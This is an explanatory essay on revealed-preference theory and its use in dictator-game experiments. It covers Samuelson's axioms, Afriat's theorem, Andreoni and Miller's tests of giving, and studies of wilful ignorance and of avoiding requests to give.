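# What choices reveal about people's values when they can avoid information or responsibility

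## What does it mean to say that a choice reveals a preference?

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chose and what else they could have chosen. Economists began using the idea in the 1930s to study shopping and later applied it to how people share money with strangers. Engineers who train AI systems make a similar inference when they estimate people's goals from their behavior. The inference gets harder when a choice affects somebody else. In experiments since the 2000s, many people acted generously when they knew the consequences but selfishly when they could avoid knowing them, avoid being asked, or share the blame.

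On her way to work on Monday, a woman notices a man collecting for a food bank only when he holds out the tin, and she gives him $5. On Tuesday she sees him from fifty metres away, crosses the street and gives nothing. Monday's choice suggests that she would rather give the food bank $5 than keep it, but Tuesday's suggests that she will walk further to keep it. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) use the comparison of crossing the street to avoid a beggar, and argue that people who behave like this are not giving out of concern for the receiver's welfare. That may be right, but she also chose freely to give on Monday. Before deciding whether the gift or the detour shows what she cares about, it helps to know how to infer a preference from a choice.

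### Samuelson's test

Economists once explained choices by saying that people choose whatever gives them the most utility, meaning a psychological quantity of satisfaction. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that once economists had stopped believing in utility as psychology, explaining behaviour by utility became circular. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), he said that Austrian economists, when asked what utility was, ended up replying that people would presumably not have behaved as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction, which amounts to saying that "people do what they do".

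He wanted a claim about prices and purchases that observation could refute. While arguing with one of his teachers, he saw that two shopping trips could be enough to refute the hypothesis that a shopper maximises anything.

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on apples and bread. In the first week, an apple costs $1 and a loaf $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. In the second week, the prices swap, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. The second basket would have cost only $8 in the first week, so she could have afforded it but chose the first basket instead. In the second week, the first basket would have cost $8, but she chose the second. Her choices reveal a preference for the first basket over the second in one week and the opposite preference in the next.

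Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who chooses A when B is affordable never chooses B when A is affordable. No fixed ranking of baskets in which more food is better than less can produce both weeks' choices. Suppose instead that she had bought 6 apples and 2 loaves in the first week, and 2 apples and 6 loaves in the second. Each basket would have cost $14 in the other week, more than she could spend, so her choices would have satisfied the axiom. They would also have revealed very little about how she ranks the two baskets, because she never had to choose between them.

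Samuelson's original proposal was more radical than the test. He wanted to define a preference as simply a pattern in someone's choices, starting again by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (1938, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). Economists have mostly not adopted this definition. The more common view now is that a preference is a mental ranking and a choice is evidence of it, though philosophers still argue about this.

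### From two baskets to many

The weak axiom compares choices two at a time. That is enough when there are only two goods, but with three or more, a shopper can pass every pairwise comparison and still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Samuelson suspected that ruling out such cycles, however long, would complete the theory, but he could not prove it. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, using a condition economists call the strong axiom.

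The version in general use today is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which also allows a person to be indifferent between two baskets. It applies to chains of choices from A to B to C and on to Z, in which the person picked each basket when the next one was affordable. GARP holds if, in every such chain, A cost at least as much as Z when the person chose Z.

Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with every good will satisfy GARP. That direction is easy. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the harder converse, that any finite set of purchases satisfying GARP could have come from a person maximising some well-behaved utility function. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set the theorem out, the purchases satisfy GARP exactly when one can find a utility number u for each chosen basket, and a positive number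 λ for each occasion, such that for every pair of occasions s and t:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the basket the person bought on occasion t, and pₜ is the list of prices that day. The term pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is how much more basket s would have cost than the basket the person bought, and λₜ converts that difference from dollars into utility. If basket s was cheaper that day and the person didn't buy it, its utility must be lower than that of the basket they bought.

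The inconsistent shopper's choices cannot satisfy the inequalities with positive λs. At first-week prices, the second basket cost $2 less than the one she bought, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁. At second-week prices, the first basket cost $2 less than the one she bought, so u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. For the consistent shopper, the other basket cost $4 more each week, so setting the two utilities equal and both λs to 1 satisfies both inequalities.

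Finding such numbers is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve easily. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) still uses GARP, or the equivalent programme, as the necessary and sufficient test. The numbers also give a utility function, in which the utility of any basket x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ) across all occasions t.

Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the choices, but usually many do. The test can rule out any choices only because it assumes that the person prefers more to less. Without some such restriction, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, every set of purchases fits a person who is indifferent between everything.

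### Another person's money as a good

The same reasoning applies when the goods are "money for me" and "money for you" instead of apples and bread. Economists study that choice with the dictator game, an experiment in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who cannot respond. The two people are usually anonymous to each other and play only once, so the dictator has no strategic reason to share. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing, but Dana and colleagues report that across several studies, dictators give away 20 to 30 percent of the money on average.

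The simplest way to write down a preference for giving is

utility = own payoff + a × the other person's payoff

where a is the weight on the other person. At a = 0 the chooser is purely selfish. At a = 1 a dollar in the other's pocket counts as much as a dollar in their own. A negative a means spite.

A single choice puts a bound on a. Suppose the options are $6 for the chooser and $1 for the other person, or $5 each. The equal option is worth 5 + 5a and the unequal one 6 + a, so a is at least 1/4 for somebody who picks the equal option and at most 1/4 for somebody who picks the unequal one. In general, a person gives whenever a is larger than the amount they must give up for the other person to receive one more dollar.

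The formula is too crude to describe how a person freely divides a sum of money. It implies that if giving away the first dollar of $10 is worthwhile, so is giving away the last, and if the first is not, none are. A dictator who gives $3 and keeps $7 fits no value of a except a = 1, at which every division is equally good. So the weight is useful mainly for choices between fixed options. For real divisions, the utility function has to be curved, so that the other person's first few dollars matter more than their later ones.

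### Does giving obey the axioms?

The best evidence for reading gifts as preferences comes from an experiment that tested whether generosity behaves like an ordinary taste. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) recruited 176 students from economics courses to play a series of dictator games in which the price of giving varied. In each game, the student divided 40 to 100 tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. Each token was worth 1 to 4 points, sometimes more to one student than to the other, and each point paid 10 cents. A typical game offered 60 tokens, worth 1 point each if kept or 2 points each if passed, so giving the other student a dollar cost the chooser 50 cents. The experimenters then paid out one randomly chosen decision for each student, so any decision could determine the actual payment.

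All the students faced eight such budgets, in which giving a dollar cost from about 33 cents to $3. The 34 students in the last session faced three more, including one in which it cost 25 cents and one in which it cost $4.

Choices can contradict each other here because the budgets cross. On one budget, each of the 60 tokens was worth 2 points to the chooser or 1 to the recipient, and on another these values were reversed. A student might pass 50 tokens on the first budget, where giving up 2 points delivers only 1, but just 10 on the second, where giving up 1 point delivers 2. The first choice gives the student 20 points and the other person 50, and the second reverses those amounts. On each budget, the student could have chosen the other outcome and had tokens left over, so the two choices are inconsistent in the same way as the shopper's.

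Only 18 of the 176 students broke one or more of the axioms, and for 14 of them an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed every violation of GARP. Andreoni and Miller measured the severity of the other four students' violations by how much they would have to shrink a student's budgets before the contradictions disappeared. Only three students, 1.7 percent of the total, needed a reduction of more than 5 percent, and the largest was 17 percent.

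A pass rate like that means little if the test is easy, so they also simulated 50,000 students who picked a point on each budget at random. Of these random choosers, 78 percent broke the axioms with eight budgets and 95 percent with eleven. In a harder comparison, they drew each simulated student's choices from those that real students had made on the same budgets, and 76 percent failed with eight budgets and 86 percent with eleven. So the real students were consistent because each stuck to a pattern of their own.

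Some of this consistency is easy to achieve, though, because a person who keeps every token every time can never break the axioms. Forty students did this, but excluding them raises the share with any violation only from about 10 to about 13 percent. The experiment also had only two "goods". In an earlier consumer study with eight goods and twenty budgets, which Andreoni and Miller cite, between 30 and 50 percent of subjects violated GARP. Two quantities are much easier to keep straight than eight, so this difference doesn't show that people are more rational about charity than about shopping.

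As one would expect, students gave less when giving cost more. Out of 40 tokens, they passed on average 8.0 when giving a dollar cost $3 and 12.8 when it cost 33 cents. In the last session the averages were 3.4 tokens at a price of $4 and 14.8 at 25 cents. In a later review of the experiment, *Giving according to GARP*, Eckel (2021) writes that people respond to the price of giving and the size of their endowment much as shoppers do.

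The students differed widely, which the averages don't show. The choices of 76 students (43 percent) fit one of three simple utility functions exactly, and Andreoni and Miller sorted the rest by which function came closest.

| Type | What the person does | Utility function | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Keeps everything | Own payoff | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Equal payoffs ("Leontief") | Makes the two payoffs equal | The smaller of the two payoffs | 14.2% | 30.4% |
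| Largest total ("perfect substitutes") | Gives tokens to whoever gets more from them | Sum of the two payoffs | 6.2% | 22.4% |

The selfish students put no weight on the other person's payoff (a = 0), and those who chose the largest total weighted it equally with their own (a = 1). Those who equalised payoffs have no single a, because how much they value another dollar for the other person depends on who has less. An average weight for the whole group would describe almost none of the students.

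For the students without an exact fit, Andreoni and Miller estimated a more flexible utility function with two parameters: how much the person favours their own payoff, and how readily they shift between the two payoffs when the price changes. They then used the full set of types to predict cooperation in their earlier experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The estimated preferences implied a cooperation rate between 6 and 22 percent, and the actual rate was about 20 percent. The predicted range is wide, but it came from different people playing a different game.

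They also checked the assumption that more is better. The 34 students in the last session saw fixed allocations, such as 10 tokens for themselves and 130 for the other person, and chose what a token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. Anyone who likes money and bears the other person no ill will would choose 10 cents. Eight students chose less at least once, mostly when the other person was ahead, giving up some of their own money to shrink the other's lead. Only one ever chose zero. With a constant negative a, a student would choose either 10 cents or zero, so modelling even spiteful choices requires a nonlinear utility function.

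Andreoni and Miller concluded that "altruism is rational", in the economist's sense that a stable utility function can describe it. This answers the objection that gifts in the laboratory are noise or confusion, and it means that a person's gift at one price helps predict their gifts at another. It does not show why people gave, because a student who gave to help and one who gave to avoid feeling mean could make the same choices in all eight budgets.

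### What the inference assumes

An observer needs to make three assumptions to infer the students' preferences from what they did with their tokens. These assumptions seemed natural in the laboratory, and the example of the woman with the food bank makes them easier to see.

One condition for inferring a preference from a choice is that the observer knows the options. Andreoni and Miller printed every budget on a sheet of paper, so they knew what each student had turned down. On Monday the woman could not walk by unnoticed, so she had to either give $5 or refuse a man who was looking at her. Her gift therefore reveals only that she preferred giving to refusing him to his face, not that she would rather the food bank had her $5. Someone who sees her on the far pavement on Tuesday and does not know about the collector will not realise that she has turned anything down.

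The observer also has to know what the chooser believed, because people usually choose an action for what they expect it to bring about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's choice of a course of higher education depends on what they think it will lead to as well as on how they value the results. The same applies to the earlier choice between $6 and $1 or $5 each. If the person who took the $6 thought that the other would receive $5 either way, they were comparing 6 + 5a with 5 + 5a. They would take the $6 whatever their a, so the choice would no longer establish the bound of 1/4. Changing the list of options can also change beliefs. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a guest happily stays at a friend's house for tea but leaves in a hurry on the next visit, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Tea and going home were available both times,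 yet the guest's choice between them reversed. The most natural explanation is that the guest learned something about the friend from the new offer.

Finally, the inference assumes that the chooser cares only about outcomes, which in these games means who ends up with how much money. This assumption is a problem in another of the encyclopedia's examples, where a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. These choices seem to contradict each other, since the guest does not want the orange. They are consistent if taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two.

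The woman's two mornings have the same structure. If we consider only the money, her choices violate the weak axiom, because she preferred the food bank to have her $5 on Monday and preferred it not to on Tuesday, though both options were available each time. But her choices may be consistent if she also dislikes refusing someone to his face. Andreoni and Miller's framework allows for this, since preferences over money can be consistent within one setting and still change with the rules, the framing or the degree of anonymity. They also noted two dictator experiments that used a "double-blind" procedure, designed so that even the experimenters could not tell who had given what. Giving in those experiments averaged 9 and 15 percent, compared with 23 percent in their own games at an equal price. Other details differed too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of being seen, but it is hard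 to reconcile with people caring only about the final amounts.

All three assumptions can fail when people can avoid information or responsibility. People may have ways out that the observer has not listed, and they may not know how their choice affects anyone else. They may also care about not having to refuse or take the blame, as well as about who gets the money.

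## What do people do when they can avoid knowing whom they harm?

A choice made in ignorance reveals little about how much the chooser cares about other people. But if the chooser could have found out for free how it would affect someone else, not finding out was also a choice, and it may reveal something about how much they care. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) describes an experiment on that decision. Moral wiggle room is any feature of a situation that gives a person an excuse to act selfishly, which in this experiment was not knowing how the choice would affect the other person.

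### The hidden-information game

One experiment started with a dictator game in which the dictator could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or both could get $5. Dictators could see all the payoffs. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74 percent of them chose $5 each, giving up a dollar so that a stranger would get four dollars more.

Other dictators saw only their own payoffs. They knew that option A would pay them $6 and option B $5, and that the other person's payoffs were equally likely to be those in either of the last two columns:

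| Option | Dictator gets | Other person gets, conflict state | Other person gets, aligned state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the conflict state, as in the ordinary game, the dictator's extra dollar cost the other person $4. In the aligned state, option A was best for both people. Before choosing, dictators could click a button to learn which state applied, and they paid nothing whether or not they clicked.

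Of these dictators, 44 percent never clicked, and 86 percent of those who stayed ignorant took the $6. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, break the results down by state. Every ignorant dictator in the conflict state took the $6, leaving the other person with $1. Of the dictators who looked and saw that their interests conflicted, 75 percent chose $5 each, nearly the same share as in the ordinary game. Among all dictators in the conflict state, informed or not, 37 percent chose $5 each, half the share in the ordinary game, where dictators could not avoid knowing.

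The percentages are consistent with only 32 dictators, 16 in each state, so two or three people choosing differently would have changed them noticeably. Some choices also look like mistakes, since 19 percent of dictators in the aligned state took option B, which left both people worse off.

### Why a fair person should look

A dictator who can see all the payoffs and puts a constant weight a on the other person's payoff chooses $5 each only if a is greater than 1/4. If the other person's payoffs are hidden and the dictator doesn't look, the other person is equally likely to get $1 or $5 under either option, an average of $3. Option A is then worth 6 + 3a to the dictator, and option B is worth 5 + 3a. A is better by $1 whatever the value of a, so not looking is worth 6 + 3a.

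A dictator with a above 1/4 who looks will choose $5 each in the conflict state, worth 5 + 5a, and option A in the aligned state, worth 6 + 5a. Each state has a probability of one half, so looking is worth

½(5 + 5a) + ½(6 + 5a) = 5.5 + 5a

Looking is worth 5½ + 5a and not looking is worth 6 + 3a, so the gain from looking is 2a − ½. This is positive when a is greater than 1/4, the same condition as for choosing $5 each in the ordinary game. Someone with a = ½ should be willing to pay up to 50 cents to look, and someone with a = 1 up to $1.50. A dictator with a between zero and 1/4 will take the $6 in both states, so looking makes no difference to them.

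The result holds even if a is not constant. For somebody who values only the smaller of the two payoffs, as some of Andreoni and Miller's students seemed to, both options are worth 3 on average if they don't look. If they look, they can always choose the option that gives both people at least $5, which raises their utility from 3 to 5.

If dictators care only about who gets how much, the 74 percent who would choose $5 each in the ordinary game should all click to reveal the payoffs. At most 26 percent should stay ignorant, and 74 percent should still choose $5 each in the conflict state. In the experiment, 44 percent stayed ignorant, and the share choosing $5 each in that state fell to 37 percent. Spiekermann concludes that theories in which people care only about how money is distributed must be wrong, because such people would always reveal the payoffs. That is slightly too strong, since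 a selfish dictator has no reason to reveal them, but there are too few selfish dictators to account for the results.

The argument works for any numbers. A person who has looked can still do whatever they would have done without looking, so looking cannot leave them worse off on average. If state s has probability p(s), and option x has utility u(x, s) in that state, then

Σ p(s) · maxₓ u(x, s) ≥ maxₓ Σ p(s) · u(x, s)

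The left side averages the results when the person picks the best option in each state. On the right, they have to pick one option for all the states. The two sides are equal if a single option is best in every state, and otherwise the left side is larger. Economists call the difference the instrumental value of the information, meaning its value for making a better decision.

The argument has well-known exceptions. In a negotiation, for example, knowing something can hurt a person if the other side reacts to that knowledge, but the recipient in a dictator game cannot react. The argument also holds only if looking takes no money or effort and the person cares only about outcomes, and either condition could fail in the experiment.

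In *Willful ignorance*, Dana and van der Weele (2026) define information avoidance using utility maximisation and the instrumental value of information. By this definition, people avoid information when they turn down free information that would have helped them get more of what they want. Trimmer and colleagues similarly restrict their discussion of deliberate ignorance to information that costs little or nothing, since it is unsurprising when people forgo expensive information.

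Avoidance in this sense is narrower than wilful ignorance, which covers anyone who does not obtain easily available information about how their choice affects others, whatever the reason. A selfish dictator who doesn't press the button is wilfully ignorant, but the information would have been no use to them. The 44 percent therefore includes some people who would have taken the $6 anyway. The fall in the share choosing $5 each better shows how much the chance to stay ignorant changes what people do.

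### Does the result hold up?

One worry was that clicking the button takes a little effort and delays the payment. Not clicking is also an omission, and people tend to judge harmful omissions less harshly than harmful acts. Larson and Capra removed most of these differences by replacing the computer with paper folders. Each dictator had to open one of two folders, labelled to show whether it would reveal the other player's payoffs. Each folder held two envelopes of cash and a payoff table, which was either complete or had question marks for the other player. The dictator chose an envelope, kept their own share and dropped the rest into a box for the recipient. The procedure was also double-blind.

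| | 2007 experiment | 2009 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose $5 each when all payoffs were in view | 74% | 78% |
| Stayed ignorant when payoffs were hidden | 44% | 53% |
| Chose $5 each after looking, conflict state | 75% | 40% |
| Chose $5 each in the conflict state, informed and ignorant together | 37% | 22% |

The pattern is the same, but Larson and Capra recruited only 54 students, half of them recipients. The 78 and 22 percent correspond to seven of nine dictators and two of nine. They report a p-value of 0.028 for the difference, which matches a one-sided test on those counts, while a two-sided test gives about 0.06. The low share of informed dictators who chose $5 each is also weak evidence, since the 40 percent seems to be two people out of five.

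*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023), the first meta-analysis of wilful ignorance, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of the game. Forty percent of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they simply received it.

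The 2007 experiment found a typical rate of ignorance but an unusually large drop in generosity, from 74 to 37 percent. That 37-point drop is more than twice the 15.6-point average in the meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because they pooled different versions of the game, but 15.6 points is a better estimate than 37 of how much the chance to stay ignorant usually reduces generosity.

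Ignorance rates vary widely around the average. In their review of experiments that used the game, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) obtained ignorance rates and sample sizes for 14 of the published articles in the meta-analysis. The rates ranged from 16 to 73 percent, with a median of 44, and in 11 of the 14 articles more than a third of participants stayed ignorant. Across all 14, 1,492 of 3,332 people did not look. Researchers have found wilful ignorance among students and online workers, with and without time pressure, and whether the money went to individuals or charities. Grossman and Hua also cite a large cross-cultural study by Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the behaviour is not confined to one region.

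### The same people, with and without the button

Most of these experiments compare one group that had to know the consequences with another that could avoid knowing them. This shows how many more people choose selfishly when they can avoid knowing, but not which of them would have chosen differently if they had to know. tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, observed the same people in both situations. They recruited online workers in 2022 and had 878 participants across four waves of data collection over ten days. In one decision, participants divided money between themselves and a charity with all the payoffs visible. In another, the charity's payoffs were hidden unless participants chose to reveal them.

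About 61 percent of participants chose the generous option both times, and 19 percent chose the selfish option both times. Another 17 percent were generous when they had to know the consequences and selfish when they could avoid knowing. Only 3 percent switched the other way, which gives a rough estimate of how often people switch for no particular reason. Roughly three-quarters of the 17 percent had stayed ignorant. The rest looked at the charity's payoffs and still chose the selfish option, so not everyone who fit the pattern needed ignorance to act selfishly.

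The rate of ignorance in this experiment was 22.5 percent, lower than usual, and the option to stay ignorant reduced generosity by about 12 points. Tho Pesch and colleagues think the design may have contributed to the low rate, because people who dropped out between waves were less generous and less conscientious than those who stayed, and participants chose ignorance less often in the later waves. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to other settings. Still, most participants gave whether or not they could stay ignorant, so the group averages don't mean that nearly everyone is generous only when they can't avoid knowing the consequences.

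### Which option needs the click

If people cared only about outcomes and clicking took no effort, it should matter little whether they had to click to see the payoffs or click to hide them. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) tested both versions, and a third in which dictators had to click either way, with the same money at stake in each.

| What the dictator has to do | Share who stayed ignorant |
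|---|---|
| Click to learn the payoffs | 45% |
| Click either way | 25% |
| Click to stay ignorant | 3% |

A default is a frame, a feature of how a choice is presented that can change behaviour without changing the outcomes on offer. Defaults could have some effect even among people who care only about outcomes, because selfish dictators have no use for the information and may keep whichever default they are given. But only about a quarter of dictators in the ordinary 2007 game were selfish, while Grossman's defaults changed the rate of ignorance by 42 percentage points. Many people who would stay ignorant by default would therefore not click to avoid the information.

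In his working paper of the same title, Grossman also had dictators say in advance what they would choose in each state, a procedure called the strategy method. Most of them then clicked to reveal the state, even though doing nothing would have left them ignorant. They had already had to decide what to do if their interests conflicted with the recipient's.

Larson and Capra's folders also forced people to choose actively, yet 53 percent of their dictators stayed ignorant, compared with 25 percent of Grossman's. Their sample was tiny and their procedure was double-blind, so it is hard to know what explains the difference. Other details of presentation have also had inconsistent effects. Grossman and Hua describe a 2025 experiment that they ran with Jo Thori Lind and Karine Nyborg, in which ignorance fell substantially when people decided whether to look on one screen and what to do with the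 money on another. Yet in Grossman's earlier work, ignorance rates were nearly identical whether the decisions were on the same screen or separate ones. In pilot studies, small changes in the wording of the question had large effects on whether people looked.

This sensitivity makes any single ignorance rate hard to interpret. If 45 percent of participants stay ignorant on a screen where doing nothing means not knowing, it doesn't follow that 45 percent of the population would rather not know.

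### What happens when the stakes change

The simple formula also predicts how dictators will respond to changes in the payoffs. Let c be what the fair option costs the dictator and b what the other person gains from it in the conflict state, so that c = 1 and b = 4 in the original game. If the two states are equally likely, the gain from looking is ½(ab − c) for dictators whose a is greater than c/b, and zero for those whose a is from 0 to c/b. Either halving the cost to 50 cents or doubling the benefit to $8 would lower the threshold from 1/4 to 1/8. If the formula is right, either change should therefore persuade the same additional people to look and to choose the fair option.

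van der Weele and Figueroa (2026), in *Inconvenient Truths*, varied both the cost and the benefit. When fairness was cheaper, more people chose to become informed, and more of those who were informed chose the fair option. They call this a multiplier effect, because a subsidy for generosity works twice. Changing how much the recipient stood to gain had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The dictators seem to have paid much more attention to their own cost than to the other person's benefit, which a single weight a cannot capture. In earlier work by van der Weele, cited by Balafoutas, Sandakov and Zhuravleva (2021), in *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game*, between 6 and 31 percent of dictators stayed ignorant, depending on the costs and benefits.

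According to Grossman and Hua, people are more likely to avoid information when the selfish option is unlikely to hurt anyone. The formula partly fits this finding. When the probability q of the conflict state is at most one half, the gain from looking in the original game is q(4a − 1) for somebody with a above 1/4. A lower q reduces this gain, but it stays positive as long as harm is possible, so a free look is still worth taking.

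Other experimenters changed the price of the information. Some dictators stay ignorant even when it loses them money, which a selfish person would never do. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) found that people were willing to pay to avoid information about a donation, but demand for ignorance was very sensitive to small sums, shifting sharply, by about 50 percent, when a small negative payment became a small positive one. So a few people may choose ignorance even when it costs them real money, while many more choose it only when it is free or nearly free.

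Charging a small amount for information can also cause wilful ignorance. Momsen and Ohndorf (2020), in *When do people exploit moral wiggle room?*, had participants buy products in a laboratory, where some purchases affected a third party. When information about these effects was free, the researchers found no strategic avoidance. When it cost a very small amount, some participants avoided it and chose selfishly, but only where they could have done a lot of good quite cheaply. At other combinations of prices and effects, people were either openly selfish or generous.

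### Where people look anyway

Several experiments found no effect from hiding the consequences. Grossman and Hua report that Lind, Nyborg and Pauls (2019) found none in a Norwegian sample deciding about charity, and they list two more null results from settings based on trust. In a typical trust game, one player hands money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. The second player is responding to someone who has already taken a risk on them, whereas a dictator has no particular obligation to the recipient.

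In *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, She and Sanfey (2023) moved a two-option dictator game online and made charities the recipients. They also found no evidence of wilful ignorance and no fall in generosity. The online setting and the charities cannot fully explain this result, because tho Pesch and colleagues used both and still found a 12-point fall in generosity. Balafoutas and colleagues found no moral wiggle room in a game about corruption, and they cite an experiment by Felgendreher that found very little wilful ignorance in purchases of ethically certified products.

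No single factor separates these cases from the ones in which people avoid the information. If the average effect is about 16 points and many of the experiments are small, some would also find no effect by chance. But because the settings vary so widely, a rate measured among anonymous strangers in a dictator game may not apply to shopping, repaying a favour or taking a bribe.

In ordinary life, other people may also volunteer the information or agree to keep quiet. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment by Soraperra, van der Weele and colleagues (2023) in which decision makers chose between competing advisers who knew the consequences. Those who did not want to know sought out advisers who suppressed the information, so the advisers did little to reduce ignorance or increase generosity. In a 2025 experiment by Mol, Soraperra and van der Weele, some third parties went along with a dictator's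 wish not to know, but most shared or withheld information according to their own preferences.

### Meat, refugees and air conditioning

It is much harder to show that someone has avoided information outside the laboratory. People who do not read about pig farming may be busy or think they already know enough. Epperson and Gerster (2026), in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, dealt with this by offering an alternative to learning that took just as long and was nearly useless. Epperson (2021), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, describes an earlier version of the study in detail.

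Students at two German universities chose between spending five minutes watching a film in virtual reality about the lives of pigs in intensive farming and rewatching a tour of the German central bank from earlier in the session. Each student made this choice at several prices, and the experimenters carried out one of the choices at random. This gave students a reason to answer truthfully, and chance decided which of the students with the same interest in the film saw it. Afterwards, the students chose between a voucher for a canteen meal with meat and one for a meal without. The researchers also had records of what the students bought in the university canteens before and after the experiment.

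About 30 percent of students preferred to watch the central bank film again even when the pig film was free. Watching the pig film reduced the share of students choosing the meat voucher by about 12 percentage points and meat purchases in the canteens by 6 to 9 points. The effect in the canteens came mostly from the first few days.

Unlike in the dictator game, the information here was unpleasant to receive. An animal rights organisation had made the film, and a narrator described the scenes from the pig's point of view. Some students may have wanted to avoid five minutes of distressing footage regardless of what it implied about their lunch. The 30 percent is therefore not directly comparable with an ignorance rate from a game in which looking means reading two numbers. Still, some people turned down free information relevant to something they do every week.

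Epperson describes other research that shows signs of similar behaviour. A majority of people in an online survey preferred not to receive information about the environmental impact of air conditioning, and residents of regions where many refugees had arrived read fewer newspaper articles about refugees. The newspaper finding is weaker evidence of avoidance, because those residents could have learned about refugees in other ways. Droz, Buechel and colleagues (2025), whom Grossman and Hua cite, tested whether eating meat leads people to avoid information about its harms. Their results were mixed, and the conclusions depended on details of the study design.

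Epperson and Gerster also compared the students who wanted to avoid the pig film with those who were willing to watch it. The avoiders who ended up seeing the film responded to it particularly strongly, so avoiding it would have made a difference to what they ate. Offering the film for free would therefore miss many of the people whose behaviour it would change most. Even among those who watched it, the change disappeared within two weeks.

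## Do people who give also avoid being asked to give?

A woman who knows what a man is collecting for, and roughly what he would like from her, may still cross the street so that he can't ask. She is avoiding the request rather than information. Psychologists noticed this kind of behaviour long before economists did. Dana and colleagues recount a 1973 experiment by Samuel Gaertner, in which a man whose accent suggested that he was African American telephoned white liberals and conservatives, pretending to have dialled a wrong number with his last dime. He asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals who heard the request were more likely than conservatives to help. But liberals were also more likely to hang up before he could ask, which someone who mainly wanted him to get help would not have done.

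### Paying a dollar to leave

In their 2006 experiments, Dana and colleagues measured whether people would pay to avoid a dictator game. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as dictators, each deciding how to divide $10 with an anonymous student in the same room, who would then receive the money and a full explanation of the game. Before passing anything on, the experimenters made the dictators a surprise offer. A dictator could take $9 instead, and the other student would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. The receivers had come for a different paid task, so they were not expecting anything from the game. Eleven of the 40 dictators took the $9.

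A dictator who cares only about how much money each person ends up with, and thinks more is better, would not leave. Leaving gives the dictator $9 and the receiver nothing. A dictator who stays can keep all $10, or keep $9 and give the receiver $1. In the simple formula, leaving is worth 9 and keeping everything is worth 10, whatever the weight on the other person. A dictator who hates inequality might prefer $9 and $0 to $10 and $0 because the gap is smaller, but $9 and $1 has a smaller gap still and gives the dictator the same $9. To rank $9 and $0 above both alternatives, a person would have to want less money for themselves and also less for the other student.

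Dictators did not leave to save time or to avoid deciding how to divide the money, because leaving did not get them out of the room sooner and they had already made that decision. But they might have felt less responsible for the receiver if they left, or preferred a situation with no choice to make. Some might have taken the $9 simply because an experimenter had offered it.

A second study tested these explanations with a private version of the game. The receiver got any gift in a payment note that thanked them for their time and called the money an additional payment. The receiver never learned that another student had decided the amount. The dictators knew this before they got the same offer of $9 to leave.

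| | Standard game, first study | Standard game, second study | Private game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators | 40 | 21 | 24 |
| Average intended gift | $2.40 | $2.67 | $1.79 |
| Left after deciding to give something | 9 of 27 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 13 |
| Left after deciding to keep everything | 2 of 13 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 11 |
| Left, in total | 28% | 43% | 4% |

The second study's two games offered the same money and the same option to leave, but in the private game the receiver would not find out about the dictator's choice even if the dictator stayed. If dictators left because they wanted less responsibility, fewer options or the experimenter's approval, they should have left the private game too. Almost none did, and the difference between the games is too large to be due to chance, even with so few students. So the dictators who left the standard game seem to have paid to keep the receiver from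 finding out.

That would also explain why the three students who had decided to keep all $10 gave up a dollar to leave. They did not want to share, but they also did not want a stranger to know that someone had refused to share. Models of guilt and shame can represent this by making the dictator's utility depend on what the receiver expects or believes.

In the private game, 13 of the 24 dictators gave money even though the recipient would never know it was a gift, and none of the 13 took the chance to withdraw it. The average gift was lower than in the standard game, but with samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

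### Who comes in, and at what price

Dana and colleagues surprised people with the exit after they had already made their choice. In ordinary life, people often know in advance where someone will ask them for money and can decide whether to go there. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, let people in four laboratory experiments choose whether to enter a situation where they could share. When staying out was free, fewer people shared, even when the researchers had given them a kindness to repay.

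The researchers also varied the price of entering. Paying people to enter brought more of them in, but mainly those who shared least. When entering cost money, fewer people entered, and those who did shared generously.

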